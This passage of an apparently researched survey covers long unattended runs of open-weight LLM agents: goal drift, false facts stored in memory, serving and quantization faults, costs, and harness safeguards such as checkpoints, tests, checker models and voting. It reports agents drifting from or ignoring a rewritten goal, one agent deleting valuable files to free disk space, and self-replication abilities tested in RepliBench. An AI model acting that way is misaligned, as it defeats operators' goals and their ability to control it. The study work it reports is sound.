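To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Agents may be imitating their own earlier behaviour, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

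Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including one open model, Qwen3-235B. They changed the score so that it measures what the agent holds at a given moment:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in the others, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 when everything is in the right shares and 1 when everything is in the wrong ones, and an agent that corrects itself returns to 0.

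Qwen3-235B and the other newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then continued for ten steps from the transcript of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B adopted the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, both closed models, consistently returned to the assigned goal.

In a third test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system message after 15 steps of a model's own work. Qwen3-235B consistently carried on with the old goal. These two results probably matter more than the first to the operator of a long run. Resuming from a bad transcript, or passing it to a stronger model, may not restore the original goal. Starting a fresh context and restating the goal looks safer.

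Other evidence comes from closed models and serves only for comparison. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving them a rule and filling the code with comments against it. In one condition, the rule was to skip a security check for speed. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task, while two other models rarely broke it. The agents mostly drifted toward security and privacy, values that their training presumably reinforced. Agents may therefore abandon a rule sooner if following it looks careless.

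No one seems to have measured goal drift in an open model over thousands of steps. Drift would also be hard to catch during a run because it builds up from actions that each look plausible, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

### Wrong facts in the notes

An agent can keep its goal and still go wrong because its facts are false. Suppose an agent that manages a shop orders 200 boxes of tea on Monday, and the supplier replies that it expects to deliver them on Thursday. The agent records "200 boxes, arrived Thursday". On Friday it advertises the tea and cancels a second order. Both decisions would serve the shop if the tea had arrived, so the agent needs to check the shelves, not be reminded of its goal.

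Models often make this sort of mistake when they write notes. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that two memory systems had made from long conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the notes lacked adequate support in the earlier conversation, even after a search beyond the passages they cited. A note might add a cause nobody had mentioned, change the time of an event or record a plan as something already done. The judges were mostly AI models, and the conversations were chats rather than logs of agents using tools, so the rate for a working agent could be quite different.

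*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a more extreme case in two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When they stored a suggestion that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86–100% of the time.

Having a second model approve each note doesn't help much. The three open models that Liu and Zhao tried as checkers approved 59–89% of the unsupported notes. Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 90% of the supported notes and 85% of the unsupported ones when it saw only the cited passages. With 313 supported notes and 78 unsupported ones, that lowers the unsupported share of notes in memory from 20% to 19%. A more careful procedure, which checked every part of a note against a wider search, would lower it to about 17%.

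### Why an error in memory lasts

While the supplier's email is still in the context, the agent can notice that "expected" doesn't mean "arrived". After a compaction or a new session, the email is gone, but the harness reloads the note every time, so the agent may act on one mistake for weeks. New notes then build on the old one ("160 of 200 boxes left"), and deleting the first note doesn't correct them.

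*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked planted errors in the memory of an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still there, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers quoted the altered record. Altered values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when memory held no other evidence, but by only 10 points when it did. The test covered only 20 scenes, but it supports keeping the original email next to the note. Rewriting the notes does not reliably remove errors. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a model that rewrites its memory can carry over claims that were already wrong.

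Errors can also spread between tasks when an agent uses its past runs as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added errors to a driving agent's starting memory, and the agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. The memory did not change during the test, but if an agent also saves its new runs, each faulty run can become an example for later ones.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer loop, in which an agent draws a wrong lesson from one task, follows it in the next, and then derives the same lesson again from the record of that second task. If someone deletes the lesson, the agent may therefore add it back to memory a few tasks later. The researchers found links between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this loop, though they don't claim to have proved it.

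They also compared several kinds of memory, using three open models on three sets of tasks. These are the success rates on new tasks, in percent, for two of the models on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments:

| Memory | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 27 |
| Rules drawn from past runs | 19 | 34 |
| Records of past runs | 20 | 44 |
| Both | 7 | 36 |
| Records, with temporary advice for each task | 31 | 53 |

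The last design uses the old records to write advice for each new task, then discards the advice. It beat plain records in all nine combinations of model and task set, though sometimes by very little. Adding stored rules to the records made results worse in seven of the nine. Even so, the paper's title overstates the case, because stored rules alone beat having no memory in all nine. Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad, by contrast, improved no model's score, but it held notes made during one short run rather than lessons from many runs.

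### Longer context windows

A simpler remedy that developers offer is a context window so large that the harness rarely has to discard anything. Gamage puts the windows of frontier models at 128,000 to 1 million tokens. Developers often support these figures with tests that ask the model to find one sentence hidden in a very long text. These tests show that a model can find a fact when asked for it, but they don't show whether an agent about to run a script will apply a rule without being reminded of it.

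Some evidence favours keeping the full text. Every model in Chen's main test obeyed the rules while they were in its context, and Mittal's models got worse faster when the harness shortened their history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet maintained near-perfect adherence over 90,000 tokens, so a long history doesn't necessarily lead to drift. But Chen's uncompressed histories were short, at about 5,900 tokens in the only test with a reported length, so they provide little evidence about a context window of a million tokens.

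Chen lists earlier studies in which models made less use of information in the middle of a long text, did worse on stress tests as the input grew, and refused forbidden requests less consistently. Gamage's trials used at most about 35,000 tokens, a small part of the available window, yet some models stopped following a rule that was still in their context. Albayaydh and colleagues describe web agents that failed in a similar way, with the information they needed still in context.

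A larger window therefore keeps a rule from being deleted, which was the main problem in Chen's tests, but the model can still neglect it. The larger window also only postpones the first compaction. At 500 tokens a step, a million tokens last 2,000 steps instead of 250. If each step adds a 10,000-token test log, they last 100 steps.

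## Servers, hardware and money

The context window an agent gets also depends on who runs the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host open-weight models, using data from the last quarter of 2025. For many models, listed prices stayed close to the developer's own, but context length, speed and error behaviour varied more. An operator who picks a model for its long window may rent it from a host that offers a shorter one, and the harness then has to compact the context sooner.

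### Between the model and its tools

A harness sends a list of messages and tools to serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM. The serving software uses a chat template to turn the list into one long text, with markers that show where each message begins. The model replies with more text, and a parser has to find the tool call in it. If the template or the parser is wrong, the agent can fail even though the model's weights are fine.

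vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a bad case with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The post's author sent a set of 4,000 test requests to K2 running on vLLM. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls in this test, all of them valid. On vLLM it made 218 valid ones.

The author found three faults. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The parser accepted only tool-call labels in Moonshot's exact format. When the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser crashed and threw away an otherwise correct call.

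In this broken state, the server still answered 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, so a monitor that only checked for responses would have detected no fault. Many harnesses treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the job, so an overnight run could stop after a few steps, and the log would look as if the agent had ended the run itself.

The label fault could also get worse during a run, because the model tends to copy labels from its history. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting old labels before the model receives them. After the fixes, K2 on vLLM made about 1,000 valid calls and 318 invalid ones. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service makes such calls impossible by restricting what the model can write.

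Newer models bring new requirements for the harness. In the *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot AI tells operators to send back the model's complete earlier replies, including its written reasoning, because it trained K3 on histories of that kind. In the card's example, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three of them. If the harness keeps only the visible answer, the model can't give the other two when the user asks. A harness written for an older model may well strip the reasoning to save space.

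### Comparing hosts with the developer's service

Moonshot built a test for these faults, the K2 Vendor Verifier, after finding that K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. The test sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host, then compares when the model calls a tool, and what each call contains, with the results from Moonshot's service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

Moonshot sells access to K2, so it benefits when other hosts look bad. But the test is open source, and the vLLM author used it to trace a large gap to specific bugs. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also cites the evaluation firm Andon Labs, which found that the official service did much better at tool calls.

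The 2026 version of the verifier came out with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores users reported came from incorrect settings for how randomly the model picks its next word. Moonshot's own service now enforces the right settings, but differences between hosts remained widespread. The new verifier has six parts, including a check of the settings, a tool-call test, and a set of mathematics problems with very long answers, which expose memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Few people with a single workstation can repeat it, and a host can change its setup soon after passing.

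Li and colleagues also found that some hosts send the wrong status code or an empty error message when something goes wrong. This matters for an unattended run because the harness uses the code to decide whether to wait, try again or give up. They recommend choosing a host separately for each request, and estimate that this would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% and nearly doubled the speed of a DeepSeek model. However, they did not check whether the hosts' answers were equally good, and they work for a company that measures and routes such requests. An agent that changes hosts at step 300 may also get a different parser. Even the same weights and input can produce different outputs on different serving software, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out, and one small difference can change every later step.

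### Compressed weights

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, most often 8 or 4, so the model needs less memory. 4-bit versions typically lose a point or two on tests with single answers, but even that small loss could compound over a long run.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer service, with 456 conversations for each combination of model, precision and type of business. In telephone support, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score hardly changed because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted a conversation as successful only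 if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between the scores grew to 16.7 points.

Only one other combination out of ten showed significant damage, and it was slight. Qwen-3.6, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, still rarely made it at 4. Rounding seems to multiply errors a model already makes, so an operator can look for the risk before compressing anything. Nor did the damage build up during a conversation. The 4-bit model's error rate stayed between 1.3 and 2 times the 16-bit model's from beginning to end, which suggests a higher hazard rate but not a faster-rising one. (Calling a missing tool is also about the most harmless mistake an agent can make, since nothing happens except an error message. Doubling the rate of wrong deletions would be another matter.)

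These conversations had a median of about 16 turns. The best evidence on longer work comes from *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), which tested Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. Earlier tests had found little or no loss near 4 bits. One existing 3-bit version scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 97.7% for the full model, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the full model did.

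Both results can be true under the compounding model. If rounding adds a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake to each of 150 calls, 37% of the runs that would have succeeded fail, but the effect would be hard to detect in a short test.

Kim then made new versions, choosing the rounding to preserve the words the model writes during agent work rather than its predictions on ordinary web text. At 3 and 2.5 bits, these solved 47 and 46 tasks, compared with 44 for the full model. The 2-bit version solved 33. These results call for caution because each model had one attempt per task, so a real loss of a few points at 3 bits is still possible, and because Kim's company publishes the compressed files. Still, they suggest that how a model is compressed matters as much as the number of bits.

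Migdał's independent test of the same model, *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, supports this. An ordinary 4-bit version matched the full model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while a 2-bit version did worse and wrote about a quarter more text on the tasks both solved. At 1 bit, the model did no better than guessing on science questions. Letting it reason longer made it do worse, because it more often used up its token budget without answering.

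Other results are messier:

- Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits in four coding models, but large changes in behaviour. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems at 16 bits without running its code and none that way in one 4-bit version, while its solutions that did involve running code rose from 10 to 25. The agents had at most five tool calls per problem.
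- Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool fails temporarily. For one Llama model and prompt, the 8-bit version was 28 points better with a lenient parser and 15 points worse with a strict one.
- Schwartz (2026), in *auto-bench*, reports that most quantized open models he tries as coding agents simply don't work. A quantized Gemma 4 got stuck in loops or couldn't write a valid tool call. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, however, he found that 8-bit and 5-bit versions of a Qwen model solved more tasks than the 16-bit version in the same file format, which ran out of time more often.

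Setup probably explains much of both Schwartz's complaint and Migdał's success. A bad template also produces loops and invalid calls, and someone who has just downloaded a 4-bit file will naturally blame the quantization.

### Memory for a large model and a small one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes because some parts use more than 4 bits (Willison, 2026). Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4-bit precision, so the operator isn't giving up a better 16-bit version. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones.

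A model this size fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the weights to 2.5 bits so that K3 fits on eight older H200 chips, which have 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Given what happened to some Qwen versions below 4 bits, an operator should test it on long tasks first.

Qwen3.8-27B takes up 55 gigabytes at full precision and 17 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The context takes about another 2.3 gigabytes for every 32,000 tokens, by Migdał's figures, which leaves room for roughly 64,000 tokens. The median context in DeepSWE is 92,000 tokens, so an agent on this card would have to compact its history partway through many of those tasks, which puts rules and facts at risk. Kim's 3-bit version needs 10 gigabytes and would leave room for more than 150,000 tokens.

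### What a day costs

Suppose an agent does DeepSWE-sized jobs around the clock and writes 1,000 tokens per call to the model. At 50 minutes per job, it finishes about 29 jobs and makes about 4,300 calls a day. The harness sends the whole history with every call, so if the history averages 92,000 tokens, the model processes almost 400 million input tokens a day.

Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics chips, gives K3's price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Hosts often charge less for text that hasn't changed since the previous call, because they can reuse the work they already did on it. The last column assumes a 90% discount on that text.

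| | Tokens a day | No discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 397 million | $1,192 | $126 |
| Written | 4.3 million | $65 | $65 |
| Total | | $1,257 | $191 |

That is between about $6,000 and $38,000 a month for one agent. The estimate is rough, and it would be lower if most calls came early in a job, when the history is short. The discount affects the total far more than the amount the model writes, and it's easy to lose. If a harness inserts new notes near the top of the instructions at every step, as Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad did, the host has to process nearly everything after them again. A stalled agent that keeps making calls costs as much as one that is making progress.

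Running a small model at home costs much less. On one workstation card, Kim's 3-bit Qwen generated 71 tokens a second with 64,000 tokens of context, or at most about 6 million a day. If the machine draws 800 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a day costs just under $4, not counting the machine. But Migdał notes that the cheapest hosts charge around 10 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model ten times the size. Six million tokens would cost about 60 cents there, plus the charge for input tokens. Hosts can charge less because one copy of the weights can serve many customers, while a lone agent leaves most of an expensive machine idle. Privacy and control are better reasons to self-host than saving money.

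### Unwatched and unsupported

Some faults depend on how much time has passed rather than on how many steps the agent has taken. A host that is up 99.5% of the time is down for an average of 50 minutes a week, which is too long for a harness that gives up after five minutes of failed calls. An agent that uses up its quota is cut off until the quota resets or someone pays for more. Khanal and colleagues lost some runs to quota and endpoint failures, even though the runs were short.

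If each job leaves 2 gigabytes of build files behind, 29 jobs a day fill a one-terabyte disk in about 17 days. The agent may then see only a strange test failure and try to fix code that was correct, or it may delete something valuable to make space, as one agent in Rahman and colleagues' study did. Logins can also expire during a long run. A login that lasts 30 days will not expire in a week-long test, and renewing it may require a code sent to somebody's phone.

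An agent with nobody to correct it can therefore still depend on people for quite a lot:

| What people provide | Rented model | Operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | The host runs the model's servers | The operator restores them after a power cut |
| Payment | Tokens, on a card that must stay valid | Electricity, internet and spare parts |
| Accounts | One with the host, plus any the agent works in | Any the agent works in |
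| Restarts | The host restarts the model, the operator the harness | The operator restarts both |
| Disk space | The operator clears the agent's files | The operator clears files, logs and old models |

Scripts can handle some of this, and a good harness can resume from saved state after a restart, but someone has to write the scripts and pay the bills. An agent is unwatched if nobody checks what it is doing, and unsupported if nobody looks after its machine, money and accounts. An agent can be one without being the other. Its operator might not check on it for a month while a hosting company's engineers look after its servers day and night, or might read every line of the log but have no spare power supply.

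"Unattended", as defined at the start, covers only the first condition. A month-long run on a well-kept server is weak evidence of how long the agent would last if its operator disappeared, since the first unpaid bill might shut it down. To last longer, an agent would have to earn money, open accounts and move to new machines by itself. In its RepliBench tests of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, such as renting servers, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Success in these simplified tests doesn't show that a model could manage the whole process under real conditions.

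## Checks, retries and votes that lengthen a run

A harness can limit how much work is lost to a power cut or a wrong step. It can restart from saved state, give each subtask a fresh context, run tests, have a second model check the work, or take a vote among several attempts. Each method deals with different faults. For example, a restart recovers from a crash, but it also restores any incorrect file saved before the crash.

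### Saving state and restarting

After each step, the harness appends the model's message and the tool's result to a log on disk. It also periodically saves a copy of the working files. A separate small program watches the agent's process and, if the process dies, starts a new one from the last saved copy and the log. *Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes an open-source coding harness that works roughly like this. Its log keeps the full history even after compaction, so the agent can look up details that a summary left out.

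Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and each step has a 0.5% chance of crashing the run. If every crash sends the agent back to the start, it needs about 30,000 steps on average to finish. If the harness saves every 50 steps, the average falls to about 1,140.

Retries help only when a failure is detected. *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon*, a post by harryfloyd, recommends splitting a job into saved chunks, each short enough that the agent has better than even odds of finishing it. In the post's example, a nightly 40-step upgrade succeeds about one night in eight with a model that gets 95% of steps right. Splitting the job doesn't change those odds by itself. But if a test detects each failed ten-step chunk and the agent redoes only that chunk from the saved state, the job nearly always gets done, in about 67 steps on average.

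Restarts can also repeat actions. If the power fails after the agent sends an invoice but before the log records it, the restarted agent may send the invoice again. A harness can reduce this risk by logging each action before the agent takes it and, after a restart, checking whether the action took place.

### A fresh context for each subtask

Reloading the whole log also puts the agent's old mistakes back into its context, which can lead to new ones. The harness can instead start each subtask with an empty context and supply only the goal, the current state of the work and the next step.

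*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among three roles. A manager, which can't operate the computer, reads the original task and a record of verified facts, then writes one subtask with acceptance criteria. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and writes a report, and the harness then discards the rest of the executor's history. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the files, logs or screen with read-only tools. The manager marks an item as done only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reported.

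With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it rose from 2.8% to 8.3% (three tasks to nine). These gains are large, but they combine the effects of fresh contexts, written criteria, independent audits and extra model calls. They may also come from a closed model, because Alibaba, where the researchers work, may not have released the weights of Qwen 3.7-Plus.

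A fresh context doesn't help with mistakes already in the files. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests. Every request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests graded the work, and the agent never saw the results. On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. The open models GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash both completed 51%, and Kimi K3 completed 44%.

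A request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one built on correct code. Restarting an agent on faulty code without telling it that anything was wrong didn't help.

### Tests after every change

In the usual procedure, the agent makes one change and the harness runs the tests. If they pass, the harness saves the new version. If they fail, the harness shows the agent the error messages and lets it try again. After a few failures, the harness restores the last good version.

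In the earlier example, repairing 90% of errors moves the halfway point of an agent with a 1% error rate per step from 69 steps to 693. Tests that catch 90% of errors have almost the same effect if every retry is as reliable as a first attempt and goes through the same tests.

Real retries are often worse than first attempts. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work. In one place in their paper, they report that agents repaired a tenth to a third of failed requests this way, and in another, a third to a half. If agents repaired between a tenth and a half of the caught errors in the example, the halfway point would be between 76 and 126 steps.

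More specific feedback helps. A single message naming the failing tests achieved about as much as sending the bare message three times. Even the bare message, sent after every failed request, raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke along the way, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The hidden tests came from the projects' original developers, and few operators have anything as good. Tests that the agents wrote themselves barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake, presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes the same misunderstanding into the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports a more encouraging result. For three open models, the odds of solving a task were roughly twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit, equivalent to a success rate of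 about 95% rather than 90%. The tests may not have caused all of this difference, since an agent that is still stuck at the deadline never runs final tests.

Testing afterwards is also too late for actions that the agent can't undo. If one step in twenty is irreversible and is checked only afterwards, the halfway point in the example drops from 693 steps to 478. The errors that get through are also likely to be the most harmful, such as wrong payments and deletions. The harness should hold irreversible actions until a check has approved them.

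### A second model as checker

Many jobs have no tests, so operators sometimes give the instruction and the result to a second model, which accepts the work or returns it with objections.

Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The three open models and the four Claude models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The best of the lenient models caught 23% of errors, which in the example would move the halfway point from 69 steps to 90, assuming the agent repaired every error caught.

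False alarms are harmful because correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a better checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps. In 1,000 steps with ten errors, 99 of its 108 alarms are false. In tests with two closed models, the researchers rejected correct work at random, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the work intact. If each of the other 2% introduces an error, 99 false alarms add about two errors to the one the checker missed, and the halfway point falls from 693 steps to about 230.

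In the experiment, rejecting one in ten correct requests lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking.

Results also depend on how the checking is organised. The harness in *VeriHarness* (2026) investigates claims on which several attempts disagree separately from claims on which they all agree. Its scores fell on every benchmark when the two investigations shared a context. Training the verifier may also help, as it did for Scout, a small verifier by Rahman and colleagues.

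### Voting among several attempts

To take a vote, the harness asks for several independent answers from the same starting point and uses the most common one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The halfway point moves from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the model calls.

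This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one error in ten comes from a step so misleading that every attempt gets it wrong. The halfway point is then about 560 steps, and extra votes can't raise it above 693. A vote can't correct an error that all attempts share, so *VeriHarness* investigates the claims on which they all agree.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta's ten models all failed the same 16% of chains (about 45) on their first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains that all ten failed would have been less than one.

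Voting also requires the harness to compare answers. Two correct Go functions rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers would treat them as disagreeing. The vote has to come before the action, because comparing results after three agents have been told to delete a file can't prevent a mistaken deletion.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of voting. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

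Each move was a separate subtask with its own model calls. The model received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the position that would result, which the harness passed to the next subtask. The context therefore never grew, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks.

For each move, the harness collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing correctly with a required lead of k is

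p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. A run therefore has a 50% chance of reaching about 670,000 steps without a wrong vote, compared with 2,300 steps for a simple majority of three. The average step needs only 3.06 answers, because the harness requests more only when answers disagree. The lead k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks cost only slightly more per step. If each agent handles several moves at once, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves, because whole sequences seldom match.

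The harness also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong, though one step still took 18 rounds.

The system solved the whole puzzle without an error, using OpenAI's small closed model GPT-4.1-mini. The run took more than 3.1 million answers, with at least three per move. The researchers had estimated that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would be cheapest, but they found its host less reliable than OpenAI for millions of calls. They estimated that GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other closed models they considered.

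The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next step, whereas an agent porting a program may need a detail about empty postcodes that it learned 180 steps earlier. With the strategy fixed, each move has one right answer, so the harness can count identical votes. The researchers also knew the right answers beforehand, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required vote lead before paying for the full run.

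Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. Such programs could often do real jobs that closely resemble it, too. The researchers wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure, and they leave open how to find a good way to split up a task. They report only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers, for a system that splits up problems by itself.

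### The same model in different harnesses

Several studies in 2026 kept an open model fixed and changed only the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open models on 642 software tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran others on 445 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged where there were repeated runs:

| Model | Study | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Third harness |
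|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 (Pi) |
| Kimi K3 | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 97.5 | 97.7 | 96.0 (Pi) |
| Inkling | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 89.9 | 91.6 | 84.1 (Pi) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Liu and Han | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Liu and Han | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Liu and Han | 70.9 | 66.6 | 69.7 (Claude Code) |

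For most of these models, changing the harness moves the score by less than five points, and no harness is best for all of them. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly everything, so a harness can help them only a little. Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed 13% of the outcomes, the same share as switching the harness, while switching the model changed 26%.

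The largest gap in the table probably comes from one setting. When a reply from Qwen3.8-27B reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

Harnesses differ more in cost and token use than in success rate. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold.

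A harness can also change how an agent fails. In one group of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early 66% of the time in its developer's harness, ZCode, and 29% of the time in another harness, Inspect. It failed to act 1% of the time in ZCode and 37% of the time in Inspect, so the total failure rate was nearly the same. An operator who is away would probably prefer Inspect, since an agent that does nothing is less likely to cause damage.

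Adding a reviewer had mixed results in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested whether agents followed banking rules. Across four models, the harness with a reviewer handled 92.1% of cases correctly, compared with 87.3% for the worst of the five harnesses. One Qwen model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed no detectable difference.

The biggest gains appear when a model with a harness is compared with the same model without one. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that require searching through very long texts. Qwen3.8-27B solved none when it had to answer directly and 38.5% with its best harness, and GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% to 42.5%. Kimi K2.6 solved at most 1.5% with any harness.

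Fixing a badly connected harness can raise a score far more than switching between two working setups. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Harness or training

Chen and colleagues call the split between model and harness an open question, though they lean toward the harness in their survey. Similarly, harryfloyd, who wrote the post on chunks, bets that lasting reliability will come mostly from the system around the model.

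Very long runs need some functions that training can't provide, such as restarting a dead process or making room in a full context window. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hardest tasks ended because the history no longer fit. Runs with other harnesses also failed on most of those tasks, so the overflow prevented few successes, but it would end every run in a job of several thousand steps.

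Instructions in the harness can also affect how long an agent runs. *AutoLab* (2026) found that models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 tended to submit their work too early in mini-SWE-agent, so it added a prompt telling them to persist.

On tasks that fit into one session, the model matters more than the harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of harness 0.3% and the choice of task 32%. The ten models Cuadron and Gupta tested completed between 39% and 67% of chains in the same simple harness, and the four models they tried in three other harnesses did no better there. Evidence from closed models suggests that the harness matters less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published scores on software tasks varied by 20 points between harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,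 but by about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

Training has also improved open models on longer work. GLM-5.2 solved 13% of the multi-hour tasks in SWE-Marathon, compared with 1% for GLM-5.1, according to developer figures cited by harryfloyd. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. According to Nvidia's Nemotron report, loops also nearly disappeared after one of the later training stages.

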